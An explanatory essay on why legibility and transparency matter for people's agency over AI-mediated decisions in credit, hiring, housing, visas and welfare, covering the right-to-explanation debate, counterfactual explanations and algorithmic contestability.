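# Legibility and transparency as conditions for people's agency over AI-mediated decisions

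## What does it mean for a decision system to be legible?

A decision system is legible when the people it concerns can find, understand and use information about it. Lenders, employers, insurers and public agencies use software to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a benefit payment or a visa. An AI-mediated decision is a decision about a person that a model makes, recommends or substantially shapes, whether or not a human signs it. The model is a program that turns data about someone into a score, a category or a recommendation, often using rules derived from past cases by machine learning. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system to make decisions about people, and the developer is the one that built it.

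A phone company might refuse a customer a monthly contract. The customer gives a name, an address and a date of birth in a shop, and a minute later the assistant apologises and offers a prepaid card instead. (A refusal of this kind in Austria reached the Court of Justice of the European Union.) The customer may not know that a model was involved. The refusal may be based on a score that a credit agency calculated from data the customer has never seen, some of it perhaps about another person with the same name. A rule then turned the score into a refusal, for example by denying contracts to anyone under 600. Someone had a reason for choosing 600 rather than 550. Someone at the phone company or the agency may be able to reverse the refusal, but the customer doesn't know who.

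The customer cannot see the system's data, its model, or the threshold at which a score becomes a refusal. The institution's purposes in using the system, the people responsible for it, and the routes of appeal are also hidden. Explaining the system does not necessarily explain the institution. Suppose the company tells the customer, correctly, that two late electricity payments on file pulled the score down to 580. The system is now fairly clear, but if one of those payments was on time, the customer still has to find out which company can correct the record and whether anyone will then look at the application again. *The Khipu Problem* (2026), a paper on how institutions keep track of work spread over many actors, describes systems that are "locally explainable while remaining institutionally illegible". Such a system can give a persuasive rationale while hiding who had the authority to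 act and what the approval covered. The paper is concerned with anyone who must later rely on the records, but a refused applicant needs much the same information, sooner and in plainer words.

### Transparency, explanation and legibility

Transparency is the availability of information about a system or institution to people outside it. *Varieties of Transparency* (Andrada, Clowes and Smart) points out that the word has a nearly opposite use in the philosophy of technology, where a tool is transparent when its user stops noticing it and attends only to the task. An instant credit check is transparent to a shop assistant in that second sense, even though neither the assistant nor the customer can see how it works. This section is concerned with the first sense. The paper adds that no fixed list of facts would make a system transparent in this way, because a regulator and a user who both want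 to know whether it is trustworthy may need different information.

An explanation is narrower, because it accounts for why a particular decision came out as it did. *Transparency you can trust* (Felzmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, 2019) separates prospective from retrospective transparency. Prospective transparency tells people beforehand how a system reaches decisions in general, as a web page about credit scoring does. Retrospective transparency shows afterwards how and why the system reached a particular decision. The sentence about the two late payments does this, so it is an explanation. A counterfactual explanation states which small change in the inputs would have changed the outcome, for example that the score would have been 610 with one late payment instead of two. That could help a customer who wants recourse, which means changing their own circumstances to get a different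 result next time. A customer who paid on time wants contestation, which means showing that the decision was wrong so that the company reverses it.

Legibility requires more than transparency or explanation. In *Human-Data Interaction*, Mortier, Haddadi and colleagues (2014) proposed a field that studies how people deal with data about them and with the systems that process those data, and organised it around legibility, agency and negotiability. They argue that making the processing transparent is not enough, because it is often technical and complex and the people concerned do not grasp its implications. For them, legibility has two parts. People must know that someone is collecting data, which a cookie notice can more or less achieve. They must also know what the data are and what follows from them, which is much harder because many of the data are inferred rather than supplied by the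 people concerned. For example, one company deduces preferences from browsing, and another company's system treats them as observed facts. The phone customer could review everything they had told the company and still not find the score.

Mortier and colleagues describe agency as the capacity to act within these systems by opting in or out and by correcting both data and inferences. Applied to decisions, agency is a person's capacity to avoid, correct, challenge or change a decision about them, alone or with others. Negotiability is the ability to revisit earlier choices as circumstances, laws and attitudes change. Neither requires people to manage their data constantly. Mortier and colleagues expect that many people will want to step in only occasionally, out of curiosity or because something has gone wrong. They call legibility a precursor to conscious agency, but their paper is a research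 agenda and they do not test this claim.

Policy writers have since applied the term to AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks over many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent's legibility as its capacity to represent its decision-making in terms accessible to deployers, operators, users and the outsiders it affects. The document distinguishes this from auditability, which is whether someone can reconstruct what the agent did. A complete log can make an agent auditable even if only an engineer can understand the log.

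Canada's system for sorting visitor visa applications shows how much an institution can publish about a decision system without making it legible to applicants. The immigration department released an impact assessment, with 65 questions on risk and 41 on ways of reducing it, along with a peer review by the National Research Council. The model is a decision tree, a branching series of tests that a person can follow by hand, and the department kept it over more complex models because it was easier to explain. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares these documents with posts from five Reddit forums where applicants trade advice. One poster described a friend who needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours, reported having C$1,500 for the stay, and was refused for insufficient assets. Forum members respond to such refusals by comparing cases and sharing rules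 of thumb, such as showing proof of property ownership or getting a leave letter from an employer.

The evidence is thin in places. Only about 5% of some 3,200 posts came from groups that dealt specifically with this visa, and Das and colleagues do not present them as representative. The software can approve an applicant's eligibility but cannot refuse anyone, so a human officer made that refusal, and officers do not see the rules the software uses to sort the files. The applicant's trouble was more with the institution's criteria than with the decision tree. The published assessment would have helped little with either, since it gives few details of the features the model uses and states that many of the supporting documents are not public.

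### Who is legible to whom

In the social sciences, legibility usually refers to how well institutions can read people, rather than the reverse. The political scientist James C. Scott used the word in his book *Seeing Like a State* to describe how governments make their populations easier to administer. *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010), a commentary on the book, quotes a passage about the state's attempt "to arrange the population in ways that simplified the classic state functions", including taxation and conscription. Surnames are a standard example. Scott's essay for Cato Unbound, *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), contrasts official names with local ones. Villagers' customary names identify a person or place precisely and concisely, but only to people who already know the village. Officials need names that a stranger can use in any village.

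For AI-mediated decisions, the question is whether the institution is legible to the person. The phone company can look up the customer's payment history in seconds, but the customer has no way to find out the company's threshold. Scott's point about names also applies to this reversed case, because a document, like a name, is legible only to particular readers. Canada's impact assessment may be useful to a government reviewer but useless to someone packing for a connecting flight.

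Being legible to an institution can help people as well as harm them. In the debate over Scott's essay, which Cato Unbound summarises, the economist Brad DeLong replied that a state cannot protect people it cannot see, and suggested that legibility might have no fixed relation to liberty. Similarly, a lender has little basis for assessing an applicant who has no credit record. Scott closed by warning that large actors in a market will often see like a state too.

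Machine learning has changed how such actors classify people. In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism*, Farrell and Fourcade (2023) compare it with the paper bureaucracies that Scott described, which relied on broad and often crude categories. People could generally recognise the ones they belonged to, such as married, female or Irish. Machine learning discards less information and can place people in much narrower groups, which may suit them better but often have no name in ordinary speech. In one of their examples, Netflix assigns each viewer to one of more than two thousand "microcommunities" and moves viewers between them as they watch. Farrell and Fourcade write that conscious agency "is only possible when people know about the classifications". People who know their category can grow into it, dispute its boundaries or deny that they belong, and officials may then redraw it. A learning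 system instead updates its categories from the clicks and purchases of people who have no idea that they have responded to anything.

Farrell and Fourcade's main example is credit in the United States. Until the 1970s, lenders routinely judged applicants by race, sex or marital status, or excluded poor and mainly Black neighbourhoods altogether, a practice known as redlining that anyone could see on a map. After the law banned such categorical discrimination, lenders turned to individual scores, and later to models that use signals as weak as a phone's average battery level. Farrell and Fourcade argue that racial disparities persisted but became harder to see and harder to fight collectively. People with a score of 580 have no way of finding one another, whereas residents of a redlined district at least knew who else lived there. Visibility alone was never enough, however, since by the same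 account officials largely ignored the public's complaints about the failures of the old bureaucracies.

### Three sources of opacity

Opacity is the lack of legibility. In a 2016 typology, Jenna Burrell traced it to secrecy, a lack of technical expertise, and the complexity of machine learning. *Four Facets of AI Transparency* (Larsson, Haresamudram and colleagues, 2023) builds on her typology.

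A credit agency's scoring formula might be short and still be illegible to applicants because the agency guards it as a trade secret. Mortier and colleagues saw a direct conflict between making such algorithms legible and protecting what is often a company's core intellectual property. Legislators can compel disclosure or, if they accept the company's interest in secrecy, let an auditor inspect the formula in confidence. An audit may protect applicants, but it doesn't tell them how they are scored.

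If the agency published its formula as source code, most applicants would lack the expertise to read it. Safety data sheets pose the same problem in American workplaces. Employers must post one for each hazardous substance, but in a study cited by Fung, Graham and Weil in *Full Disclosure* (2007), workers understood only about 60% of the contents. Plainer writing helps, and so does someone who can interpret the material, such as a union's safety representative. Governments also often propose education. Larsson and colleagues are wary of relying on it alone, because a policy that expects people to teach themselves about AI can shift onto individuals the scrutiny that companies and authorities should face.

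A credit model that draws on thousands of weak signals may combine them in ways that match no reason a person would give, and even its engineers may struggle to explain why one applicant scored below another. A deployer can choose a simpler model, as Canada's immigration department did, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for doing so whenever the stakes are high. A deployer can also keep the complex model and add a tool that approximates its behaviour afterwards, for instance with a chart of the factors that weighed most. Larsson and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Kaur and colleagues as a reason for caution about this approach. Even data scientists in the experiment trusted such charts too much and failed to notice when the model was not working properly.

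One refusal can involve all three causes, and a remedy for one may not touch the others.

### From disclosure to response

Fung and colleagues studied what happens after organisations disclose information. They examined eighteen policies, fifteen in the United States and three international, that require companies or agencies to disclose specific facts. They described an "action cycle" in which an organisation discloses information, users take it in and change what they do, and the organisation notices and responds. The restaurant grades of Los Angeles County complete this cycle. Since 1998, restaurants there have had to display a letter from A to C, based on their latest hygiene inspection. Diners see the letter while they are deciding where to eat, and they understand it because letter grades are familiar from school. Early research found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades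 and fell at those with a C. Hygiene improved, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness.

The chemical data sheets did much worse, and poor comprehension was only one reason. Even workers who understood a sheet could find it daunting to change jobs or persuade a manager to use something else. Fung and colleagues conclude that people use new information when they value it, can understand it, and find that it fits the time and place of their decisions. They also distinguish a policy's effects from its effectiveness. For example, shoppers who read the label and switch to biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat have changed their behaviour without becoming healthier.

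For decisions about individuals, the cycle can be divided into five steps. If any step fails, disclosure no longer supports people's agency.

| Step | In the phone refusal | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The institution discloses information | The company states that it used a credit score, and gives the main reasons | It never mentions the score |
| The information reaches the person | The reasons arrive with the refusal | They sit in a privacy policy that the customer never opens |
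| The person understands it | The customer sees that a payment marked late lowered the score | The only reason given is "internal criteria" |
| The person acts on it | The customer sends proof of payment | There is no address to send it to |
| The institution answers | The company has the record corrected and reconsiders | A standard letter repeats the refusal |

Compared with a diner, a refused applicant is at the greatest disadvantage in the last step. A diner who dislikes a C grade can go to another restaurant, and the owner loses business. The phone company has already decided that it does not want the applicant as a customer, and someone refused a Canadian visa cannot get one from anyone else. The pressure to respond therefore has to come from a legal duty to reconsider, a regulator, a court, or other people with the same complaint. In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung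 (2013) give third parties a large role in this, since they can translate complex information or act on it politically, though their agendas may not match those of the people they speak for.

The same article cites chemical companies that began to cut their pollution before the public and the press had reacted to newly required figures. Disclosure can evidently improve an institution's conduct without the middle steps. People living near those plants benefited, but they had not exercised any agency.

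## Why should people's agency depend on legibility?

The claim that people's agency depends on legibility concerns what they can do about a decision, which is a separate matter from how well an institution treats them. Its defenders rely on roughly this argument:

1. To act deliberately on a decision about them, people must know that someone made it, on what basis, and what would alter it.
2. Opaque systems leave people without some or all of this knowledge.
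3. People who cannot act deliberately on a decision about them have less agency, even if the decision is correct.
4. Opaque systems therefore reduce people's agency, even when their decisions are correct.

### What people have to know

The Red Cross refused to hire Catherine Taylor of Arkansas after a background check by ChoicePoint attributed to her a charge of intending to make and sell methamphetamine. The charge belonged to a Catherine Taylor in Illinois. ChoicePoint held enough data to tell the two women apart, but its instant search did not use that data. Rubel, Castro and Pham discuss her case alongside Carmen Arroyo's in *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*. Arroyo wanted her son Mikhail to move into her apartment after an accident in 2015 left him unable to speak, walk or care for himself. The building's manager screened him with CrimSAFE, a CoreLogic tool that flags disqualifying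 criminal records, and turned him down when it flagged one. Mikhail had no criminal convictions. CoreLogic gave neither the manager nor the family any details of the record.

Catherine Taylor at least knew what she had to disprove, whereas Arroyo knew about the decision but had no specific claim to rebut. Many people denied jobs or housing through automated screening never learn why.

Both cases support the first premise, but it is too strong as stated. Someone with a right to a fresh review can demand one without knowing what went wrong the first time. Knowing the general method can also be enough to contest a decision. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022) describes an Australian algorithm that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly across fortnights. People with seasonal or irregular work received notices for debts they did not owe. Once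 campaigners publicised the method, recipients could correct mistakes without being told how the system had handled their own file.

People can also act deliberately on a false belief. A student might take politics instead of physics in the mistaken hope that it will lead to a government job. The student's effort is then not reliably connected to the result. The premise is easier to defend if it claims only that people who get a decision changed without any relevant knowledge have been lucky, and that how much knowledge they need depends on what they are trying to do.

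The second premise is close to true by definition. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, calls a system opaque to a person to the extent that the person is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. Grasping such an explanation means knowing which inputs would change the result if changed while everything else stayed the same. A person facing a system that is opaque in this sense is therefore necessarily not in a position to know some of the ways to influence it. Under this definition, opacity comes in degrees and varies from person to person. Complex code does not by itself make a system opaque, since testers can vary the inputs and record the outputs without opening the model. Vaassen accepts that such tests may lead testers to mistake a correlation for a cause, and thinks researchers have to check the tests' reliability case by case.

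Human deciders can be opaque too, since nobody can inspect what happens in the brains of a hiring committee. Some critics therefore say that demands for explainable AI impose a double standard. Vaassen's definition avoids this complaint because it applies equally to the committee. If its members never reveal that weak references sink an application, they are hiding an effective way to get the job. Vredenburgh likewise begins with a bureaucracy that has no computers, the one in Kafka's *The Trial*, whose officials arrest and eventually execute Josef K. without telling him the charge.

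### When the decision is correct

To test the third premise, Vaassen imagines a system called GOV-1 that selects people for all government jobs using a questionnaire. It picks better candidates than any human team or rival program. It is free of problematic bias, the government is accountable for its mistakes, and rejected applicants can have another system consider their application. But no one can tell how it weighs the answers. A student who hopes for a government job doesn't know whether to take an extra maths credit, keep a post in the student union or go abroad on an exchange. Even if every decision were correct, applicants would be unable to prepare. Vaassen adds that this makes applicants less responsible for the result, because people who could not have known how to qualify are less to blame for failing.

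The example is artificial, since in practice it would be hard to establish so much about a system that nobody understood, but it separates the loss of agency from unfairness and error. The applicant loses agency only if there was something they could have done. If a lottery allocates the jobs, or an insurer refuses someone because of an existing illness, an explanation gives that person no control over the result. Elanor Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, points out that the refused patient can still use the information to look for another insurer or to vote for a different healthcare system.

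Rubel and colleagues give another reason to inform people who can change nothing. They distinguish practical agency, the ability to act effectively on one's values, from cognitive agency, the ability to understand one's situation and decide what to think of it. Arroyo discovered the basis of the refusal too late to do anything useful, but she still had a claim to know that an automated check was behind it and that her son's condition had played no part in the assessment. Rubel and colleagues compare such ignorance to the effect of a kind lie, which can wrong people even if the truth would not have changed what they did.

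A claim to information based on practical agency requires that the system has restricted what a person can do in some significant part of life, and that the information would help the person correct or soften the system's effects. The claim is stronger when the system makes errors and purports to judge conduct for which the person is responsible, as a criminal records check does. A claim based on cognitive agency requires only high stakes, but usually calls for less technical information. Competing considerations can outweigh any of these claims. Rubel and colleagues exclude music recommendations and suggested driving routes, and treat insurance premiums and air fares as borderline.

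Cognitive agency is a good reason to tell people things, but it does not support the argument's conclusion if agency means the capacity to affect a decision. The conclusion then has to rest on practical agency, which requires that there be something people, or others acting with them, could do.

### A right to explanation

Vredenburgh argues that institutions have a duty to supply the missing knowledge. She bases this duty on an interest in "informed self-advocacy", which covers the abilities to represent one's interests to the people who make the rules, to plan one's conduct around those rules, and to hold decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Following the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, she treats a right as a limit on decision-makers' discretion. To justify such a limit, she has to show that it protects an important and widespread interest from a real threat, that it does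 so better than the alternatives, and that nobody could reasonably reject the burdens it imposes. The right she defends applies only to hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid.

Her main test of whether people need explanations, rather than just evidence of wrongdoing, is the case of Kyle Behm. In 2012 and 2013 he applied for several low-skill service jobs for which he was qualified. The employers all used personality tests, and they all rejected him. A friend told Behm, who had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, that he had scored "red", the lowest grade. His father, a retired lawyer, then filed a discrimination complaint with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, even though no employer had explained anything.

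Evidence was therefore enough for Behm, whose father was a lawyer, but Vredenburgh thinks most applicants like him without a lawyer for a father would never have complained. A woman who learns that she was denied a job because of her credit score is unlikely to know that the employer was using it as a sign of trustworthiness, or that it is probably a poor one. To contest the decision, she needs what Vredenburgh calls a normative explanation, which gives the rule and the main reasons for it. To plan for the next application, she needs a causal explanation of what people generally have to do to satisfy the rule.

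The Behm case also shows how much difference a lawyer makes, and Vredenburgh builds this into her proposal. Simple, general explanations are cheap but may be useless to the recipient, while explanations tailored to each individual would cost institutions too much. She would therefore require only a high-level description of the rules, and give people free experts and advocates who can apply it to their case. When Indiana automated its welfare eligibility checks, applicants received denial notices for "failure to cooperate" and could no longer call a caseworker to find out which paper or signature was missing.

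Some systems may be too complex to describe accurately, even at a high level. When the stakes are high and an institution imposes harms or distributes entitlements, Vredenburgh would forbid procedures that give people no opportunity to learn how to comply. For other benefits, she would allow more abstract explanations, as long as applicants are equally able to use them.

### Protection without understanding

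People can reasonably rely on decisions they do not understand when competent outsiders check them. Airline passengers cannot follow what happens in the cockpit, and patients take drugs whose workings even researchers do not fully understand, yet few people think that pilots or doctors wrong them by this. Regulators license both, and investigators look into accidents. The pilot is also on the plane, and the doctor is supposed to act for the patient, whereas a lender deciding whether to refuse someone has interests of its own. Even with these safeguards, passengers do not have agency over the flight, because they have sensibly given it up for a few hours.

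An exit option also protects people, because someone refused by one bank can try another without finding out why. Vredenburgh accepts that personalised explanations would matter less if governments required banks to use several different scoring models. But an exit option helps only if the alternatives differ. After the ChoicePoint error, Catherine Taylor found at least ten other companies supplying inaccurate reports about her, so a new employer might easily have bought the same mistake from another supplier.

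Regulators can protect people who know nothing about a system by examining its results. American enforcement agencies treat it as evidence of discrimination if an employer hires members of a protected group at less than about 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The employer must then justify its procedure. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, propose a similar arrangement for reliability in general, in which experts test, audit and monitor a model and the public is entitled to assurance that they have done so. But Huang and Grote do not extend this to contesting an individual decision, where the person concerned has to find the error. Even a model with an excellent record can make a wrong decision about someone if it is given the file of another person with the same name.

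### Critics of the right, and their critics

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases no such right exists. They consider explanations of individual bureaucratic decisions, explanations that would justify a decision by principles citizens can share, and explanations of an automated system as a whole. They argue that the right is either superfluous, impossible to satisfy, or a worse way of securing what matters than some other measure. They also object to demanding more justification for automated decisions than for similar matters of social and natural science policy. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to catch an unjustified decision, but think such cases are too rare and scattered to support anything as weighty as a right.

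The objection about singling out automation does not apply to Vredenburgh's version, which also covers human bureaucracies. The rarity of mistaken refusals is a more serious problem for her. She could reply that nobody knows in advance which refusals are mistaken, so people cannot use a right that applies only to those. Rubel and colleagues answer a related worry, that most people would never use the information, by comparing it with medical consent. Few patients decline treatment after hearing about it, but doctors still owe all of them the information.

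Elanor Taylor doubts that people can get the explanations they need. Suppose a lender refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history. To judge whether that is fair, the applicant must also know why loan history counts. It might indicate responsible borrowing, or it might only correlate with wealth. With complex models, she argues, engineers may be unable to identify even the factor that determined the decision, and asking the model for its reasons is like asking a cloud why it rained. A serious right to explanation would also expose banks, hospitals and governments to far more scrutiny than actuaries or bank managers ever faced. She would rather judge systems by their outcomes, such as whether they consistently favour the rich.

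But a model's owner can have reasons even if the model has none. The lender's managers chose to use the model, and people can ask them to defend its use of loan history. Elanor Taylor allows for such reasons "by proxy" but replies that companies usually conceal them too. That fairly describes present practice, but a right to explanation would be partly meant to end such secrecy. She also leaves open how well a focus on outcomes would protect individual autonomy. Hiring statistics could show that GOV-1 disfavours some group, but they would still give a student little idea of which courses to take.

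In a newer objection, published in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, Cordasco and Véliz argue that an explanation serves self-advocacy only if it is true and can be independently checked. They find that these requirements conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker, whether a person or an AI system, cannot fix the criteria beforehand and has to discover them. They conclude that self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right to an explanation. Where institutions do owe people a full explanation, the grounds are legality, fairness and trust. Vaassen and Vredenburgh could accept the conflict and still hold that applicants' ability to plan is worth some loss of accuracy. Neither side's argument settles how much, and the answer may well differ between a job and a welfare payment.

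Other defenders don't rely only on self-advocacy. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) recommends against using AI in ways that largely replace human decision-making and leave people only to check its outputs. If AI has a more limited role, officials may be able to explain their decisions even when they use an opaque system for support. Behrends, Basl and Grant, in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration and sometimes violate them by using opaque systems. This argument seems to apply even to an applicant who would never read an explanation, so it strengthens the case against opacity more than the case that legibility gives people agency.

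### Understanding without control

Some writers deny that legibility would be enough for agency. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford set out ten limitations of transparency as an ideal. They object to the common assumption that people who can see a system can therefore understand and govern it. One of Vaassen's examples illustrates the gap between seeing and understanding. A rejected applicant might learn that the application activated node 64879508 in a neural network, which inhibited another node. This causal explanation is true, but the applicant can do nothing with it.

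Catherine Taylor understood her problem, but ChoicePoint told her that it could not alter its data sources. PublicData.com, another company with false information about her, had a policy of not changing its records when people reported inaccuracies. Rubel and colleagues therefore recognise a claim to correct false information, separate from the claim to know about it. A correction may also come too late, since employers and landlords rarely reverse a decision after a criminal background report turns out to be faulty. Vredenburgh agrees that an explanation of why someone lost a state benefit cannot overturn the decision if there is no appeals process, but adds that an appeals process is equally useless to people who cannot tell whether they should appeal.

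Edwards and Veale worry about how much work it takes to exercise individual rights. In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, they fear that the search for a right to explanation in European data protection law could encourage a "transparency fallacy", which a reviewer for Jotwell describes as a false sense of individual control over complex and far-reaching systems. In a follow-up article, *Enslaving the Algorithm*, they write that individual rights in privacy law have long placed an unreasonable burden on the average person. Catherine Taylor had to deal with one company after another, including a tenant-screening firm that had added the charges of a Chantel Taylor in Florida to her report. Someone with less time, or less confidence in dealing with companies, would benefit less from the same rights.

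Edwards and Veale are more optimistic about the technology than Elanor Taylor, and think meaningful information about a model's logic is easier to provide than people commonly suppose. They think this makes the transparency fallacy worse, because it creates the illusion of a remedy. They do not reject individual rights, but would give more attention to impact assessments, judicial review and agencies that act on users' behalf. Vredenburgh's free advocates meet part of their objection, if there is funding for enough of them.

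### Who has to understand?

Legibility might be a precondition of agency in three senses, depending on who must understand the decisions. The most demanding sense requires each person to understand the decisions that affect them. Vredenburgh herself thinks it neither realistic nor desirable to expect this of people without support, since they have other things to do with their lives. This requirement would also mean that Mikhail Arroyo could have no agency over where he lived, however well his mother represented him. Huang and Grote cite an argument by Grote and Paulo that most lay people lack the statistical and specialist knowledge to interpret algorithmic explanations correctly. If so, most people could not meet the requirement and would therefore lack agency over these decisions.

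A more plausible version is that someone acting for the person must understand. Carmen Arroyo tried to do this for her son, and caseworkers and union representatives do it as a job. Rubel and colleagues accept that an advocate may receive the information instead. The person keeps their agency as long as the advocate pursues what the person wants, and the original argument still holds if its first premise covers people acting together. But the person still has to know that there was a decision and whom to ask for help. Behm's father could file a complaint only because a friend had passed on the test result. The advocate needs information too, and Carmen Arroyo had none because CoreLogic gave only a verdict.

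The weakest version is that someone, such as a regulator, a court or an auditor, must be able to understand a decision when it matters. Publishing documents does not achieve even this if no competent reader takes an interest. Kemper and Kolkman (2019), in *Transparent to whom?*, hold that there is no algorithmic accountability without a critical audience. Airline passengers have this kind of protection, and by itself it gives people subject to AI-mediated decisions no more agency than passengers have in the air. They have more if they can start an inquiry. Vredenburgh suggests that applicants in Behm's position could each report their rejections to a free advocate, who would put the cases together and look for a pattern. The advocate could then explain which rules the employers seemed to have broken, although no applicant could have seen the pattern from a single rejection.

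## What must a person know to change or overturn a decision?

Suppose a lender approves only applicants whose estimated probability of repayment is above 0.60. Its model gives one applicant 0.57, so the lender refuses her. Her file shows an income of £28,000 and debts of £9,000. If she earned £31,000 and nothing else changed, the model would give her 0.61, so she might get the loan next year by finding better-paid work. But the £9,000 includes a £5,000 car loan that she has already paid off. With the correct debt of £4,000, the model gives her 0.64, and she should get the loan now.

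A loan applicant who accepts a refusal as valid and raises her income to qualify is using recourse. If she suspects the refusal was a mistake and seeks to have her file corrected, she is contesting it. An applicant who is told only about her income could spend a year making up for an error in the lender's records.

### What would have to be different

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organisations give people counterfactual explanations of automated decisions, including favourable ones. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because she earned £30,000, and would have offered her one if she had earned £45,000. Everything else about the applicant stays the same. Ideally, a counterfactual changes as little as possible, so that it describes what philosophers would call the closest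 possible world in which the outcome is different.

Software can find such a statement without inspecting the model's internals, so the lender doesn't have to reveal how the model works, and the applicant doesn't have to understand millions of variables. But the statement describes the model and need not reflect anything true about the world. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a woman who trusts a man because he is a Capricorn. "If he were not a Capricorn, she would not trust him" correctly explains her belief, even though star signs have no bearing on honesty. Likewise, the sentence about earning £31,000 is true if the model treats income that way, whether or not people who earn £31,000 repay more often.

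Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactuals to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. Most later research has focused on getting a better decision next time. The smallest change that would alter a decision is often poor advice, because the person may be unable to make it, as when the change is to be three years younger. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest offering several counterfactuals, chosen based on what the person can change.

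Even a feasible change can have side effects. Huang and Grote cite an objection by Karimi and colleagues that counterfactuals describe a different situation without showing how to reach it, and usually ignore how one feature affects another. If the loan applicant changes employer to earn the extra £3,000, her time in the job drops to zero, which may lower her estimate again. Karimi and colleagues would instead recommend the least demanding set of actions, using a causal model that includes these effects. The advice also holds only while the lender keeps the same model and threshold.

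Good advice of this kind gives people back the ability to plan, which applicants to GOV-1 lacked. But an institution that tells people how to qualify also steers their behaviour, and some critics find this paternalistic. Recourse can also change a person's score without changing the facts behind it. If the applicant raises her estimate to 0.61 without becoming better able to repay, she gets a loan on which she may default.

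### Three standards for a decision

To decide when a challenge should succeed, we need a standard for what makes a decision wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, hold decision-makers to their own standards. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and a school wants to fail students who cheated. Neither can observe repayment or cheating directly when it decides, so each makes an estimate from things it can measure, such as salary or exam answers, and compares the estimate with a threshold.

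In the loan case, let y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. Let x be her true features, p(x) the true probability that someone with those features repays, and τ the threshold. The lender doesn't know x or p, so it uses the recorded features x̃, which may contain mistakes, and its model's estimate p̂. These quantities give three decisions, which can differ.

| Decision | The lender approves if | What the answer depends on |
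|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | y = 1 | Whether the applicant would in fact repay |
| Epistemically correct | p(x) > τ | The true probability of repayment, given her true features |
| Actual | p̂(x̃) > τ | The model's estimate, given the features on file |

A refusal is normatively contestable if the applicant would have repaid, and epistemically contestable if her true features warranted approval at the lender's own threshold. "Normative" here refers only to the principle the lender has committed itself to, whatever its moral merits.

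Suppose the file is accurate and the applicant's probability of repaying is 0.57. The refusal is then epistemically correct, because 0.57 is below the threshold of 0.60. But she would more likely than not have repaid, so the refusal is probably normatively incorrect. The lender accepted such mistakes when it set the threshold. A lower threshold would mean fewer wrongful refusals and more defaults. Freiesleben and colleagues call this trade-off inductive risk and consider setting the threshold an ethical choice. The applicant cannot prove in advance that she would repay, so her realistic options are to show that the lender misjudged her features or to bring new facts.

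Freiesleben and colleagues do not examine challenges to the standards themselves, such as a student's claim that using AI in an exam should not count as cheating, or an applicant's claim that 0.60 is too strict. They leave these out because most disputes never reach a court, and in a negotiation a lender will find it hard to dismiss an argument based on its own principles. Such arguments work best when both sides want creditworthy people to get loans. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that many disputes are adversarial, and leave open who would then provide the evidence or mediate.

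### Why an absurd explanation proves little

Many researchers have expected explanations of a model to supply the evidence for challenging its decisions. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, Selbst and Barocas gave the most detailed account of how this would work, in 2018. They argued that people can find grounds for a challenge by comparing an explanation with their intuitions about how such decisions should be made. For example, if an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan improves the chance of approval, an applicant can reasonably object that this makes no sense.

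Freiesleben and colleagues found a case of this sort in German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 borrowers labelled as good or bad risks. They trained a decision tree on it, computed a counterfactual for every applicant the tree rejected, and picked the one who was closest to approval. The tree rejected this applicant's request for 1,344 but would have approved a request for 1,382.

If two almost identical applications deserve the same answer, then one of the tree's two answers is wrong. The applicant can't conclude from this that the mistake was the refusal, because perhaps the tree should have refused both amounts.

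An artificial example from the same paper shows how this can happen. Each person has a value between 0 and 1 that equals their true probability of repaying, and the lender should approve only people above the threshold of 0.5. A bad model instead approves only people between 0.25 and 0.75. It refuses a person at 0.20 but would approve her at 0.26. She has found a real inconsistency, but the error is the approval at 0.26, so she has no claim to a loan. Freiesleben and colleagues call her decision "somewhere contestable", meaning that the model makes a wrong decision either for her or for someone similar to her.

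LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) estimates how strongly each input pushes the result up or down. It generates many slightly altered versions of an application, records the model's output for each, and fits a weighted sum of the inputs, g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, to those outputs. For the German applicant, LIME gave the requested amount a weight of +0.0614, so according to LIME, too, a larger request helped. If larger loans are riskier, and the weighted sum fits the model closely enough, some of the model's estimates near this applicant must be wrong. This is an even weaker finding than an inconsistent decision, because a wrong estimate can still fall on the right side of the threshold. In the artificial example, the model's estimate falls from 1 to 0.5 as the true probability rises from 0.5 to 0.75, yet everyone in that range rightly gets a loan.

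The Anchors method looks for conditions that are sufficient for a decision. It might find that when debts exceed £8,000 and income is below £30,000, the model refuses 95% of similar applications whatever their other details. The applicant may know a sound rule that supports approval, such as that people with large savings should get the loan. If more than 5% of all the sampled applications satisfy both the anchor and her rule, the model must have refused at least one application that it should have approved, though not necessarily hers.

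All three inferences assume that the person's intuition is right, and it may not be. Two applicants can be alike in everything except that one is 17 and the other 18, and a lender can properly refuse only the younger. A very high income may come from volatile self-employment. The German Credit model was also easy to fault. Freiesleben and colleagues let the tree grow without limit to illustrate a model that fits its training data too closely. It was right about 68% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time. But the logical point holds for better models too.

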